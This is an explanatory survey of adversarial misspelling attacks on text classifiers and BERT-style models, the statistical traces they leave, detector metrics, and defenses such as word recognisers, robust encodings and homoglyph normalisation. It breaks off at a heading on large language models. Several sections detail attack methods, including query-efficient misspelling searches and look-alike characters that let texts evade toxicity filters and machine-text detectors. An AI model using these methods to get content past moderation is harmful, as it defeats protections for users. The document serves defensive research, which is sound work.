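# Adversarial misspellings and the statistical traces that attacks leave in text

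## How text attacks work and why they leave traces

An adversarial attack on a text classifier changes a few letters or words so that the classifier assigns a different label while a person still reads the same meaning. The altered text is called an adversarial example, the classifier is the target model, and the edits are the perturbation. *TCAB* (Asthana, Xie and colleagues, 2022), a benchmark of 1.5 million attacked texts, gives an example from a film review. The classifier correctly labels "the acting is amateurish" as negative. One attack drops a letter, giving "the acting is aateurish", and another replaces the whole word, giving "the acting is enthusiastic". Both attacks change the label to positive.

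Only the misspelling fits the definition. "Enthusiastic" is not a synonym of "amateurish", as Asthana and colleagues acknowledge, and a person would relabel that sentence too. Such failures are common. When five paid annotators rated each of 5,581 attacked texts from the benchmark, the original label still applied in 67.6% of cases. The share was about four in five for abusive comments, but only about half for texts that express a sentiment. *Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples* (Mozes, Stenetorp and colleagues, 2020) contains a closer synonym swap, in which "a smart sweet and playful romantic comedy" becomes "a impertinent odoriferous and playful romantic comedy". The target model's prediction changed from 99.9% positive to 56.3% negative. The new version is strange English, and a strict reader could dispute whether it still praises the film.

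This kind of strangeness is one example of a trace, a measurable difference between attacked and ordinary text, either in the text itself or in a model's response to it. Detectors are procedures that rely on traces to decide whether an input has been attacked.

### From text to answer

A classifier computes with numbers, so it first splits a text into tokens and looks up each token's number in a fixed vocabulary. Token size matters a good deal for misspellings, so *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition* (Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton, 2019) compares several input formats. A word-level model takes whole words and maps every out-of-vocabulary word, meaning any word missing from its list, to one shared "unknown" symbol, so "aateurish" and "amateirish" become the same input. A character-level model takes single letters, so it can represent any misspelling, but every changed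 letter changes its input.

Word-piece models lie between the two. One example is BERT, a Google language model that many classifiers are built on. These models keep common words whole and split rarer ones into fragments, so a misspelling breaks a familiar word into pieces that seldom occur together. For example, "aateurish" might be split into "aa", "te", "uri" and "sh".

From the tokens the model computes a score $z_i$ for each possible label and turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one, usually with the softmax function:

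$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The classifier outputs the label with the highest probability. With two labels, the output changes at 50%, and the inputs where the two labels tie form the decision boundary. An attacker only has to make a wrong label slightly more probable than the right one.

### The attack loop

Yin, Li and colleagues (2022), in *ADDMU*, give the usual formal definition. For a model $f$, an original text $x$ and a set of constraints $C_1, \dots, C_n$, an altered text $x^*$ is an adversarial example if

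$$f(x^*) \neq f(x) \quad \text{and} \quad C_i(x, x^*) = 1 \text{ for every } i.$$

Each constraint is a yes-or-no test of whether the two texts are close enough in, for example, grammar or meaning. Yoo, Jang and colleagues (2022), in *Detection of Word Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, add that the model's original answer must have been correct. In practice, software runs these tests and no person checks the result, so a swap like "enthusiastic" can count as a success.

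Finding an adversarial text is a search problem. *TextAttack* (2020), a public software toolkit, builds every attack from four parts: a goal function that determines whether the attack has succeeded, a transformation that generates edits, constraints that reject unsuitable edits, and a search method that selects what to try next. The survey *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing* (2021) uses the same four parts.

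The most common form of the loop begins by ranking the words of the text by influence. For each word, the attack queries the target model with that word removed and records how far the probability of the original answer falls. *Natural Language Adversarial Defense through Synonym Encoding* (2019) calls this drop by its usual name, word saliency. Starting with the most influential word, the attack proposes misspellings or replacements and discards those that fail the constraints. Of the rest, it keeps the edit that most lowers the probability of the original answer. It repeats this for the next word in the ranking until the answer changes.

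Attacks vary widely in the constraints they place on changes to a text. *TextDecepter* (2020) says these constraints should preserve meaning, correct grammar and natural-sounding language. TextFooler, a widely used word-level attack, approximates the first two by checking that a replacement is the same part of speech and that the old and new versions get similar vectors from a sentence encoder, a model that turns sentences into vectors. Pruthi and colleagues instead rely on the psycholinguistic finding that readers cope well with jumbled letters inside a word, so their attack leaves the first and last letters alone and skips function words and words of fewer than four letters.

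Attacks also differ in how much access to the model they need. Some use the model's gradients, which show how a small change in the input would change the output. Many need only the output probabilities, and *TextDecepter* needs only the predicted label. Whatever their access, attacks tend to need many queries. Yoo and colleagues counted an average of 625 per text when TextFooler attacked a classifier built on RoBERTa, a successor of BERT.

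### Which step leaves which trace

Attacked texts contain rare words because of where the replacements come from. A word-level attack picks them from a limited list, such as the synonyms in WordNet (a dictionary of English synonym sets) or a word's nearest neighbours in a vector space. The words worth replacing in a review are often common ones such as "smart" or "good", and most of their listed synonyms are less common. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020) gives the example of "wherefore", a synonym of "why" that has been out of fashion for centuries. Mozes and colleagues found that substitutes were rarer on average than the original words in every attack they tested, including a baseline that swaps random words for random synonyms. Since that baseline does no searching, the synonym list alone must be enough to produce the trace. Letter edits usually leave something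 rarer still, a string that no dictionary contains.

The constraints on an attack mostly compare the new text with the original, and fewer of them test whether anybody would have written the new text. "Odoriferous" can pass for a synonym of "sweet" in a dictionary, but people do not call comedies odoriferous. Such substitutions produce improbable wording, which researchers measure with perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability that a language model assigns to each token.

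Ranking directs the edits to the words the answer depends on. The new answer therefore tends to depend on a few inserted words, and a defender can often restore the old one by removing or replacing them. In the romantic comedy example, putting "smart" and "sweet" back restored the 99.9% positive answer.

Most attacks stop searching at their first success, so their results tend to lie just past the decision boundary, which is consistent with the 56.3% in the same example. Yin and colleagues found that some detectors owe much of their success to using this closeness to the boundary as a shortcut.

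### The attacks by name

Nine attacks recur in research on traces. Asthana and colleagues ran eight of them for their benchmark, and Mozes and colleagues tested the ninth, PWWS (probability-weighted word saliency).

| Attack | What it changes | How it chooses |
|---|---|---|
| DeepWordBug | Letters: swaps, substitutes, deletes or inserts them | Ranks words by influence and edits the top ones |
| TextBugger | Letters, sometimes whole words | Ranks words and requires similar sentence meaning |
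| VIPER | Letters, in favour of look-alike characters | Picks characters that are visually close to the original |
| Pruthi | One or two letters inside words | Tries every permitted edit until the answer changes |
| HotFlip | Chiefly letters | Uses the model's gradients to find the most influential ones |
| PWWS | Words, using WordNet synonyms | Combines each swap's effect on the answer with word saliency |
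| Genetic | Words, using neighbours in a vector space | Breeds a population of altered texts and recombines them |
| TextFooler | Words, using near-synonyms | Ranks words, then checks part of speech and sentence meaning |
| BAE | Words, using BERT's suggestions for the context | Ranks words and requires similar sentence meaning |

*Understanding, Detecting, and Separating Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Samples in Text Classification* (2022) describes the word-level attacks TextFooler, PWWS and BAE as the same procedure of repeated substitution, with different rules for choosing which word to replace first and what to replace it with. Heavier edits do not reliably bring more success. In the benchmark of Asthana and colleagues, DeepWordBug altered about 20% of the words in a text on average and still produced more successful attacks than any other method.

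### From spam to toolkits

People used misspellings to get past automatic filters well before researchers built attacks on neural networks. Pruthi and colleagues point to spammers, whose disguised words researchers were already studying in 2005 and 2006, and to internet users who adopted similar spellings to evade automated censorship.

Language researchers at first paid little attention to misspellings. According to Sperduti and Moreo's *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing* (2025), most text on the web before about 2010 was fairly well edited, and misspellings were mainly handled by correction tools. Social networks then brought in less carefully edited text, and from 2018 a group of studies showed that neural models, including translation systems, were noticeably less accurate on misspelled input. By then, work on images had established that changes too small to notice could mislead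 a classifier, and researchers were applying the idea to text. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) reviewed text attacks that changed spelling, words and sentence structure.

Toolkits then made these methods easy to use. *TextAttack* appeared in 2020 and a similar package, OpenAttack, in 2021, both with published attacks ready to run. Asthana and colleagues expect many attackers to use the most convenient attacks from such packages instead of writing their own. If they are right, the traces of a few public attacks are worth knowing in detail. Their expectation doesn't cover a determined attacker who writes a new attack.

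### How to measure a detector

A detector gives each input a score and flags the input if the score passes a threshold. Write TP for the attacked texts it flags, FN for the attacked texts it misses, FP for the ordinary texts it wrongly flags and TN for those it lets through. The standard measures are then:

$$\text{true positive rate} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN} \qquad \text{false positive rate} = \frac{FP}{FP+TN}$$

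$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP} \qquad F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN}$$

The true positive rate is the share of attacks that the detector catches. Precision is the share of flagged texts that are attacks, and F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. All three depend on the threshold. AUC, the area under the curve of true positive rate against false positive rate, covers every threshold. It equals the chance that a random attacked text scores above a random ordinary one, so 50% is no better than guessing.

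Yin and colleagues and Yoo and colleagues both describe the true positive rate as the share of real attacks among the flagged texts, which is precision. Their numbers nevertheless follow the standard definition, the share of attacks that are flagged, and arithmetic confirms it. With equal numbers of attacked and ordinary texts, F1 equals 2 × TPR / (1 + TPR + FPR), where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. In one test by Yin and colleagues, the true positive rate is 67.1% and the false positive rate is 10%, so the formula gives an F1 of 75.8%, the value they report.

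Testing on equal numbers of attacked and ordinary texts makes detectors easier to compare, but it gives higher precision and F1 than they would have where attacks are less common. Mozes and colleagues tested a detector based on word frequency against PWWS attacks on a RoBERTa classifier of film reviews. It caught 76.4% of the attacked reviews and wrongly flagged 9.3% of the ordinary ones, for an F1 of 82.3%. In that balanced test, about 89% of the reviews it flagged had been attacked.

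If the same detector instead screens 100,000 inputs, of which 100 are attacks, it catches about 76 of the attacks. It also wrongly flags 9.3% of the 99,900 ordinary texts, or about 9,290. Fewer than 1% of its flags are now correct, although its detection rate and false-alarm rate haven't changed.

A stricter threshold reduces false alarms, but they can still outnumber the attacks caught. Yoo and colleagues allow a false positive rate of 10% in their experiments and argue that the field should tighten this standard as detectors improve. At 1%, the example would still produce 999 false alarms, so even if a detector caught all 100 attacks, only about 9% of its flags would be correct. For half of its flags to be correct, a detector that catches 76.4% of attacks would need a false positive rate below 0.08%.

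## How misspellings mislead classifiers and how they are repaired

A detector can only flag a misspelled text, but the intended words are often recoverable, so a defender can also correct the spelling and classify the corrected text. Much of the research on this starts from 2019 experiments by Pruthi and colleagues, who measured how much one or two misspellings could reduce a classifier's accuracy and then built a corrector to restore it. BERT was new at the time, so their figures describe the classifiers of that period. A later section covers misspellings given to large language models.

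### Four edits and an exhaustive search

The attack has four edits to choose from:

- A swap exchanges two neighbouring letters ("beuatiful").
- A drop removes a letter ("dwnbeat").
- An add inserts a letter ("beautkiful").
- A keyboard edit replaces a letter with one beside it on a QWERTY keyboard ("beaytiful").

All four follow the rule that a word's first and last letters stay in place. *Robsut Wrod Reocginiton via Semi-Character Recurrent Neural Network* (Sakaguchi, Duh and colleagues, 2016) includes eye-tracking measurements from 2006 that partly support this rule. In normal sentences, readers' eyes rested on each point for an average of 236 milliseconds. The average rose to 244 milliseconds when the letters inside words were jumbled, 246 when the endings were jumbled, and 259 when the beginnings were jumbled. Jumbled endings were thus barely worse than jumbled middles on this measure,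 although readers had to stop more often. The results support keeping the first letter in place more strongly than keeping the last.

When one edit is allowed, the search tries every possible edit. When two are allowed, it keeps the single edit that left the classifier least confident, then tries every edit on the remaining words. The computation therefore grows linearly with sentence length rather than quadratically, but the search can miss pairs of edits that would have worked. This makes the two-edit results an upper limit on how well a classifier would do against the best possible pair.

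Pruthi and colleagues define the robustness of a classifier $C$ as

$$R = \mathbb{E}_s\left[\min_{s' \in A(s)} \mathbb{1}[C(s') = y]\right]$$

where $A(s)$ is the set of misspelled versions of a sentence $s$ and $y$ is its correct label. The bracket equals one only if the classifier labels every version correctly, so a single successful misspelling counts as a failure for the whole sentence. This is a much harsher test than average accuracy on text with random typos.

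Pruthi and colleagues also checked whether the misspelled reviews still expressed the same opinion to a reader. Of 50 that the classifier got wrong after the attack, 48 did, compared with 49 of 50 untouched reviews. The sample is small, but the opinion survived far more often than in the attacked sentiment texts from the benchmark described earlier, where the original label still applied only about half the time.

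### Why smaller tokens gave the attack more options

The number of possible misspellings varies greatly between the four edits. "Beautiful" has seven inner letters, which allow six swaps and seven drops. Any of 26 letters can be inserted into any of eight gaps, which makes 208 insertions. Doubling an inner letter gives the same string whether the copy goes before or after it, so seven of these are duplicates and 201 are distinct. Keyboard edits add about 30 more misspellings, depending on which keys count as neighbours.

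A word-level classifier maps almost all of these misspellings of "beautiful" to the same "unknown" symbol, so the attack can only hide the word or occasionally turn it into another word in its vocabulary. A character-level or word-piece classifier receives each misspelling as a different input, which gives the attack more than 200 chances to find one that changes the classification.

Pruthi and colleagues found that classifiers working with letters or fragments coped worse with misspellings than those working with whole words, even though letters and fragments let a classifier use what is left of a misspelled word. They tested four input formats on film reviews labelled positive or negative. Three of the classifiers were BiLSTMs, networks that read a sentence word by word in both directions, and the fourth was BERT. The table shows their accuracy in percent when the attack could use any of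 the four edits.

| Classifier | No attack | One edit | Two edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM, whole words | 79.2 | 58.6 | 40.2 |
| BiLSTM, words and characters | 80.5 | 56.6 | 35.6 |
| BiLSTM, characters only | 70.3 | 32.6 | 14.0 |
| BERT, word pieces | 90.3 | 45.8 | 24.6 |

BERT was the most accurate classifier on clean text, but one edit left it less accurate than the simple word-level network. Two edits reduced its accuracy to 24.6%, well below the 50% expected from guessing between two labels. The score is this low because, for about three reviews in four, BERT was already wrong or the search found edits that made it wrong.

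BERT differs from the other three models in design and training as well as in tokens, so its drop in accuracy can't be attributed to word pieces alone. The three BiLSTMs allow a cleaner comparison. One edit lowered accuracy by 20.6 points for the word-level version, 23.9 for the mixed version and 37.7 for the character-only version, which supports the explanation based on the number of available inputs. The results for single edit types also support it. BERT's accuracy fell further with edit types that make more misspellings possible, to 64.1% with swaps, 59.2% with drops, 54.3% with keyboard edits and 46.2% with added letters.

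The remaining parts of a misspelled word may also be less useful than they look. In a 2022 experiment described in Sperduti and Moreo's survey, Benamar and colleagues compared misspelled French words with their correct forms in two French versions of BERT. The average similarity between the tokens of the two forms was 19% for legal text, 27% for emails and 39% for medical text.

Random misspellings harm classifiers far less than deliberately chosen ones, at least in some tasks. The same survey recounts that in 2007 Agarwal and colleagues corrupted up to 40% of the words in news texts, and classifiers still sorted the texts by topic almost as well as before. They suggested that most of the damaged words carried little information about the topic and that plenty of informative words remained. An attacker misspelling a one-sentence film review targets the few words that most affect the classification,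 and the review has few other words the classifier can use.

### Training on misspellings

An obvious defense is to train the classifier on misspelled text. Pruthi and colleagues tried this in two ways. In data augmentation, they added a randomly misspelled copy of each training example. In adversarial training, they attacked the classifier, added the successful misspellings to its training data, retrained it, and repeated this until its accuracy under attack stopped improving.

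Adversarial training raised BERT's accuracy under a one-edit attack from 45.8% to 47.0%, while data augmentation lowered it to 41.0%. Under a two-edit attack, both methods reduced accuracy, from 24.6% with no defence to 20.2% with adversarial training and 15.8% with data augmentation. The retrained classifiers made few errors on their training data but did not generalise to misspellings of new words.

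One general reason for this, according to Sperduti and Moreo's survey, is that letters combine in so many ways that no training set can cover them. The survey also describes a 2018 study by Heigold and colleagues in which models trained on one kind of artificial misspelling lost accuracy on the other kinds.

### Recognising words before classifying them

Pruthi and colleagues instead propose putting a word recogniser in front of the classifier to correct misspelled sentences before the classifier labels them. Because the recogniser learns from ordinary text to which its developers have added misspellings, it needs no labelled examples, and one recogniser can serve several classifiers.

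It is based on the semi-character network of Sakaguchi and colleagues, which represents each word by three parts joined into one vector:

$$x = \begin{bmatrix} b \\ i \\ e \end{bmatrix}$$

Here $b$ marks the first letter, $e$ marks the last letter, and $i$ counts the letters in between without recording their order. For "University", $b$ has a one for "U", $e$ has a one for "y", and $i$ has a two for "i" and a one each for "n", "v", "e", "r", "s" and "t". Each part has one entry for every character the system supports. Pruthi and colleagues used 66 characters, so each word became a vector of 198 numbers.

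The network reads these vectors in sequence, so it can use the neighbouring words, and outputs the most probable word from a fixed list for each position. Pruthi and colleagues' version uses a list of 10,000 words and reads the sentence in both directions.

With this design, swaps do not affect the recogniser. "Beautiful" and "beuatiful" have the same first letter, last letter and inner letters, so their vectors are identical. Dropping or inserting a letter changes one count by one, so the vector stays close to the original. In tests by Sakaguchi and colleagues, the network restored 98.96% of words with jumbled inner letters, 96.70% of words with an added letter and 85.74% of words with a missing one. Enchant, a widely used spelling checker, restored 57.15%, 88.54% and 37.01% respectively. A character-level network that depends on letter order restored only 17.17% of the jumbled words.

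Missing letters are the hardest misspellings to repair because deleting a letter removes information. "Place" without its "l" is "pace", which is also a correct word, and "mss" could come from "mess", "mass" or "miss".

Ignoring letter order also has a drawback, since different words can get the same vector, as "form" and "from" do. Sperduti and Moreo (2025), in *Typoglycemia under the Hood*, counted such collisions in the British National Corpus, a large collection of English texts. Only 1,372 of about 1.09 million distinct words, or roughly 0.12%, shared a vector with another. But some of these words are very common, such as "from", "there" and "three", so about 2.55 million sentences in the corpus contained at least one of them.

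They then hid the ambiguous word in each of those sentences and compared BERT's scores for the candidates. BERT gave the correct word the highest score 96.58% of the time. The rest of each sentence was spelled correctly, so the result shows how much clean context helps but doesn't cover texts in which the neighbouring words are also misspelled.

### Three fallbacks for unknown words

A recogniser with a list of 10,000 words can't name every word it meets. Sakaguchi and colleagues had left words outside the list out of their evaluation. Pruthi and colleagues object that this makes accuracy depend on the choice of list, and that rare words are exactly where an attacker would look for an opening. When their recogniser outputs "unknown", one of three fallbacks takes over:

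- Pass-through hands the word to the classifier as it stands, misspelling included.
- The neutral fallback replaces it with a word such as "a", which is about equally common in positive and negative reviews.
- The background fallback consults a second recogniser, trained on a larger collection of film reviews with a vocabulary of about 78,000 words.

To measure correction on its own, the researchers misspelled every word of four or more letters except function words and counted how many words were wrong after correction. The word error rate was 10.2% with pass-through, 10.6% with the neutral word and 6.9% with the background recogniser. It was 11.2% for After the Deadline, the best free spelling corrector they could find, and 8.7% for the background recogniser used alone. The background recogniser has more words to confuse with one another, and word frequencies in its training text differ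 from those in the test reviews.

The next table compares the fallbacks as protection for BERT. Sensitivity, in the third column, is explained below.

| Fallback | Word error rate | Sensitivity | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy, one edit | Accuracy, two edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (BERT alone) | – | – | 90.3% | 45.8% | 24.6% |
| Pass-through | 10.2% | 30.3% | 89.8% | 68.0% | 58.5% |
| Background | 6.9% | 14.7% | 89.3% | 73.0% | 67.5% |
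| Neutral word | 10.6% | 11.3% | 88.3% | 75.0% | 68.0% |

All three protect BERT far better than adversarial training does. The recogniser can't distinguish a word with swapped letters from the correct spelling, so swaps don't affect accuracy with the neutral fallback, which stays at 88.3%. With pass-through, accuracy drops to 85.5% because a rare word that the recogniser fails to identify reaches BERT with its letters still swapped.

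### Why the most accurate corrector was not the most protective

The background fallback makes about a third fewer word errors than the neutral-word fallback, yet it protects BERT slightly less. The difference in protection is larger for the word-level BiLSTM. Without a defence, one edit reduces that classifier's accuracy to 58.6%. The background fallback raises it only to 59.6%, while the neutral-word and pass-through fallbacks both raise it to 63.2%.

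Pruthi and colleagues explain this with a quantity they call sensitivity, which measures how many different inputs an attacker can still produce once the corrector has done its work:

$$S = \mathbb{E}_s\left[\frac{\#_u\big(V(W(s'_1)), \dots, V(W(s'_n))\big)}{n}\right]$$

The $n$ misspelled versions of a sentence are $s'_1$ to $s'_n$. $W$ is the corrector, $V$ converts its output into the classifier's tokens, and $\#_u$ counts the distinct results.

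In an invented example, there are seven ways to drop an inner letter from "beautiful", and the recogniser restores the word in four cases and outputs "unknown" in the other three. The neutral fallback replaces each "unknown" with "a", so the classifier can receive only two different sentences, and the sensitivity is 2/7, or 29%. Suppose the background recogniser instead restores one of those three and turns the others into "bountiful" and "dutiful". It makes two errors rather than three, but the classifier can now receive three different sentences, so the sensitivity rises to 3/7, or 43%, and one of the wrong words may be enough for the attack to succeed.

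The sensitivity of pass-through depends on the classifier that follows it. In the same example, a word-piece classifier receives three different misspelled strings and one correct word, so the sensitivity is 4/7. A word-level classifier maps the three strings to the same unknown symbol, which brings the sensitivity back to 2/7. The measurements show the same pattern, with pass-through at 30.3% for character and word-piece classifiers but only 11.3% for word-level ones. For word-level classifiers, the background fallback is the most sensitive of the three fallbacks, at 13.1%.

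Sensitivity values are comparable only between fallbacks tested on the same type of edit. For the neutral fallback, sensitivity is 17.5% for swaps and 0.8% for added letters, although added letters do much more damage. The gap comes from dividing by $n$. A corrector that always gave the same output would score 1/6 on the swaps of "beautiful" and 1/201 on the insertions.

The evidence for sensitivity as a general law is modest, because it comes from only three fallbacks and the differences between some of them are fairly small. The reasoning is still sound, because an attacker needs only one bad output and can search for it, while an average error rate gives errors that change the answer the same weight as errors that don't.

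### The cost on clean text

A corrector also alters text that nobody has attacked. On film reviews, the neutral fallback lowered BERT's accuracy by two points. The drop was larger on a paraphrase task, in which the classifier predicts whether two news sentences mean the same thing. Accuracy on clean pairs fell from 89.0% to 84.0% because the recogniser did not recognise some correctly spelled names and replaced them with "a". This removes evidence that is rarely needed to classify a film review but can matter for paraphrase, for example when the two sentences name different companies.

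With pass-through, accuracy stayed at 89.0% on clean pairs and dropped to 84.5% under one edit and 81.5% under two. BERT alone fell to 60.0% and 31.0%. The neutral fallback scored 82.5% under both attacks, so on this task it beat pass-through only against two edits, and by one point. The test had 200 pairs, so that gain amounts to two pairs, and the neutral fallback's five-point loss on clean text amounts to ten.

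Specialised vocabulary makes the problem worse. *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) describes a persistent trade-off in biomedical text between catching real errors and leaving valid abbreviations, gene symbols and chemical names intact. It adds that language models can fix visible errors, but their results often differ from run to run and they leave no word-by-word record of their changes.

### Giving a word and its typos the same code

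Jones, Jia and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Encodings*, tested the corrector against a much stronger attacker, who can make one edit in every word but must still leave the first and last letters unchanged. Under these rules, "The movie was miserable" has 431,842,320 misspelled versions. An average film review has about $10^{97}$, compared with five million when the attacker can change only two words.

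When an attack searched a tiny part of this space, the accuracy of BERT with the neutral-word corrector fell from 78.2% to 35.3% on average across six language tasks. On film reviews alone, it fell from 89.6% to 53.2%. The 75.0% that Pruthi and colleagues reported therefore depended heavily on limiting the attack to one edit.

The replacement that Jones and colleagues propose doesn't try to recover the original word. It gives words that are easily confused by typos a shared code, in these steps:

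1. Take the 100,000 most frequent words and link any two that a single edit can turn into the same string. "At" and "aunt" are linked because both can become "aut".
2. Sort the words into groups, using these links, and replace every word in a group with its most frequent member.
3. Give a misspelled string the code of the most frequent word it could have come from. "Aet" could come from "at" or "abet", so it gets the code for "at".
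4. Replace a string that matches no listed word with a mask symbol.
5. Train the classifier on text in this coded form.

The choice of groups involves a trade-off. If all words shared one code, no typo could change anything, but the classifier would learn nothing either. If every word had its own code, typos could often push a word into the wrong one. Jones and colleagues measure the two sides as stability and fidelity:

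$$\text{Stab} = -\sum_i \rho(w_i)\,|B(w_i)| \qquad \text{Fid} = -\sum_i \rho(w_i)\,\lVert v_i - \mu_{c(i)} \rVert^2$$

Here $\rho(w_i)$ is the frequency of word $w_i$, $|B(w_i)|$ is the number of distinct codes its typos can map to, $v_i$ is the word's vector, and $\mu_{c(i)}$ is the frequency-weighted average vector of its group. Grouping a rare word with a common one lowers fidelity only slightly, because the average stays close to the common word's vector, but grouping two common words lowers it a lot.

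One version of the method maximises stability alone by grouping all words connected through any chain of links. This puts "at" and "about" together, although no single typo connects them. A second version starts with every word in its own group and merges groups only while this increases a weighted sum of stability and fidelity.

Stability resembles low sensitivity, but Jones and colleagues design their codes to be stable, whereas Pruthi and colleagues measured the sensitivity of correctors they had already designed. Stability also makes exact testing possible. For about 66% of the film reviews, every permitted combination of typos produces the same coded text, so no permitted attack can change the classifier's answer. Most other texts have only a few coded versions, and a computer can check them all.

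With the second version of the codes, BERT's worst-case accuracy averaged 71.3% across the six tasks. The 35.3% figure comes from a limited search, and a fuller search would probably have lowered it further, widening the gap between the two.

The defense lowered average accuracy on clean text from 86.2% to 76.1%. The largest drop, 15.5 points, was on the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. The guarantee also covers only the edits its rules allow, which exclude two edits in one word and inserted spaces.

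### Correcting the tokens instead of the words

A spelling corrector that outputs words must pick one even when a misspelling is ambiguous. *MockingBERT* (Jezabek and Singh, 2022) avoids this by outputting vectors like those that BERT assigns to word pieces. Its network takes the text letter by letter, predicts where each word piece ends and outputs a vector for that piece. It is trained on misspelled sentences to reproduce the pieces and vectors that BERT would have used for the correctly spelled versions. An ambiguous misspelling can then get a vector that lies between those of two words. The classifier does not need to be retrained.

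Jezabek and Singh also designed an attack that needs fewer queries. It scores each word in advance by how much more often the word occurs in texts of one class than in texts of the other, and misspells the highest-scoring words first. With up to 40 words to change, it lowered BERT's accuracy on long film reviews from 88% to 26.6% and needed 83 queries per review on average. The exhaustive one-edit search of Pruthi and colleagues needed 1,574 queries and lowered accuracy only to 66.8%. An attacker who doesn't mind leaving more misspellings can therefore lower accuracy further with far fewer queries.

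In their main comparison, the attack could change ten words per text. The figures are percent accuracy on 500 texts from each collection, and "codes" means the second version of the robust encodings.

| Text and attack | BERT alone | BERT with codes | BERT with MockingBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long reviews, no attack | 88.0 | 78.6 | 86.8 |
| Long reviews, letter edits | 60.6 | 72.0 | 70.6 |
| Long reviews, letters and spaces | 58.6 | 53.8 | 69.0 |
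| Single sentences, no attack | 91.4 | 75.8 | 86.2 |
| Single sentences, letter edits | 42.2 | 72.6 | 57.0 |
| Single sentences, letters and spaces | 38.8 | 33.8 | 56.8 |

The codes protect single sentences much better as long as the attack changes only letters. If it can also split or join words, BERT with the codes does worse than BERT alone. As Jezabek and Singh note, Jones and colleagues did not design the codes for such edits. These edits hardly affect MockingBERT, because its training data included split and joined words. It also loses less accuracy on clean text.

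Most of MockingBERT's resilience comes from that training data. Without misspellings in training, it scored 56.4% on long reviews under letter edits, below plain BERT's 60.6%. Training BERT itself on the same misspellings lowered its accuracy to 53.6%, which agrees with the earlier failure of data augmentation. In both studies, misspelled training text helped a component trained only to recover the intended words or tokens, but did little for a classifier that learned only from the final label.

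### Look-alike letters

Some attacks replace letters with look-alikes, so the word still looks correct. The Cyrillic "а" and the Latin "a" are nearly indistinguishable on a screen but have different character codes, so a tokenizer treats them as unrelated. These substitutions are easier to repair than ordinary misspellings, because a table can map each look-alike to the Latin letter it imitates.

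A character-conversion table can repair look-alike substitutions only if it maps each look-alike to the letter it imitates. In *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification*, Creanga and Dinu (2026) replaced 20% of the characters in machine-written texts with look-alikes, and 41% of the texts then evaded a RoBERTa-based classifier trained to recognise machine writing. NFKC, a standard Unicode procedure that merges variant forms of the same character, had no effect because it doesn't convert letters from one script to another. Mapping look-alikes to Latin letters before tokenization cut evasion to 2%.

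Le, Lee and colleagues, in *Perturbations in the Wild*, found similar effects for two of the named attacks. Their version of VIPER, which adds accents to letters, changed RoBERTa's classification of every toxic comment it attacked. Removing accents first reduced its success rate to 9%. Their version of DeepWordBug relied on look-alike characters, and normalising accents and look-alikes cut its success rate against BERT from 56% to 4%. TextBugger, which also swaps, drops and inserts ordinary letters, still succeeded 73% of the time against a combination of accent removal, look-alike mapping and a neural spelling corrector, compared with 76% against no defence.

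### The misspellings people write

All the attacks described so far follow rules that researchers devised. People who want to get a word past a filter instead repeat letters ("diiirty"), insert hyphens ("de-pres-sion"), write a word as it sounds ("republikan") or capitalise part of it to make a point ("democRATs"). Several of these changes fall outside the limits that correctors assume. "Diiirty" is already two edits away from "dirty", and a writer can always add another "i".

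Le and colleagues checked how often rule-made misspellings appear in real comments. They used each attack to misspell offensive words, then searched for the misspellings on Reddit and in 34 million comments on news sites. On Reddit, a misspelling counted only if at least 50 different people had used it. About 52% of TextBugger's misspellings met that threshold, but only 7% appeared in the news comments. For VIPER and DeepWordBug, the share in the news comments was below 0.3%.

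They then built an attack called ANTHRO, which takes its misspellings from a collection of more than 600,000 that people had written. They found these by searching about 18 million sentences for strings that sound like a given word and differ from it by only a few letters. To match sounds, they extended Soundex, an old indexing method that gives "Smith" and "Smyth" the same entry. Their version also treats "@" as "a" and "0" as "o".

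About 82% of ANTHRO's forms met the Reddit test and 56% appeared in the news comments. Part of this advantage comes from the source sentences, which themselves included Reddit posts and news comments. Readers' judgements are better evidence. Crowd workers who compared one text from each attack mostly chose ANTHRO's as closer to the original meaning, with an average score of 0.82, where 0.5 would mean no preference. When they chose which text a person was more likely to have written, ANTHRO's score was 0.71. Professional annotators gave similar answers. The faults they found in TextBugger's output included misspellings such as "dub" for "dumb", which is a different word that the rules of Pruthi and colleagues would also allow.

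Human-written misspellings were also harder to correct. The neural spelling corrector lowered TextBugger's success rate by 14.7% on average and ANTHRO's by 7.5%. Le and colleagues say this is because such correctors learn from lists of common errors and from random changes to letters.

Training the classifier worked better here than it had for Pruthi and colleagues. When the researchers trained BERT on human-written misspellings from a separate set of news comments, ANTHRO's success on toxic comments fell from 72% to 30%. A likely reason is that people reuse one another's spellings, so a collection from one source covers much of what appears in another, which is not true of the 201 ways to add a letter to "beautiful". A classifier that used only the sound codes of words reduced ANTHRO's success to 2%, but it became vulnerable again when the attack could also use TextBugger's misspellings,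 which often change how a word sounds.

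## What misspellings do inside large language models

A large language model (LLM) generates text by giving every possible next token a probability based on the tokens before it. Most LLMs, like BERT, receive a misspelled word as several fragments.

### One letter, several tokens

*Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "young", which is normally a single token. Adding a stray "e" makes it "youneg", which the tokenizer splits into "you" and "neg", neither of which relates to age. In an example from *LiteToken* (2026), a third "s" splits "assembly", normally one token, into "ass" and "sembly". "Sembly" is left over from how tokenizers build long tokens out of shorter ones. It rarely occurs in ordinary text, so a model gets little training on it.

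In *When Is Noise Response Universal?*, Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026) replaced 10% of the characters in a text at random, or deleted 10% of its words, and counted how many tokens changed in five families of tokenizers. Replacing characters changed 6 to 10 times as many tokens as deleting words. Much of the difference is because a text has several times more characters than words. Each replaced character changed 2.7 to 3.7 tokens on average, and each deleted word changed 1.0 to 1.7.

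The damage depends on more than the number of changed tokens. When misspelling and deleting words changed the same number of tokens, deletion moved the model's representation of the text about three times as far. Unlike a deleted word, a misspelled one still carries some of its meaning.

### How the layers rebuild a word

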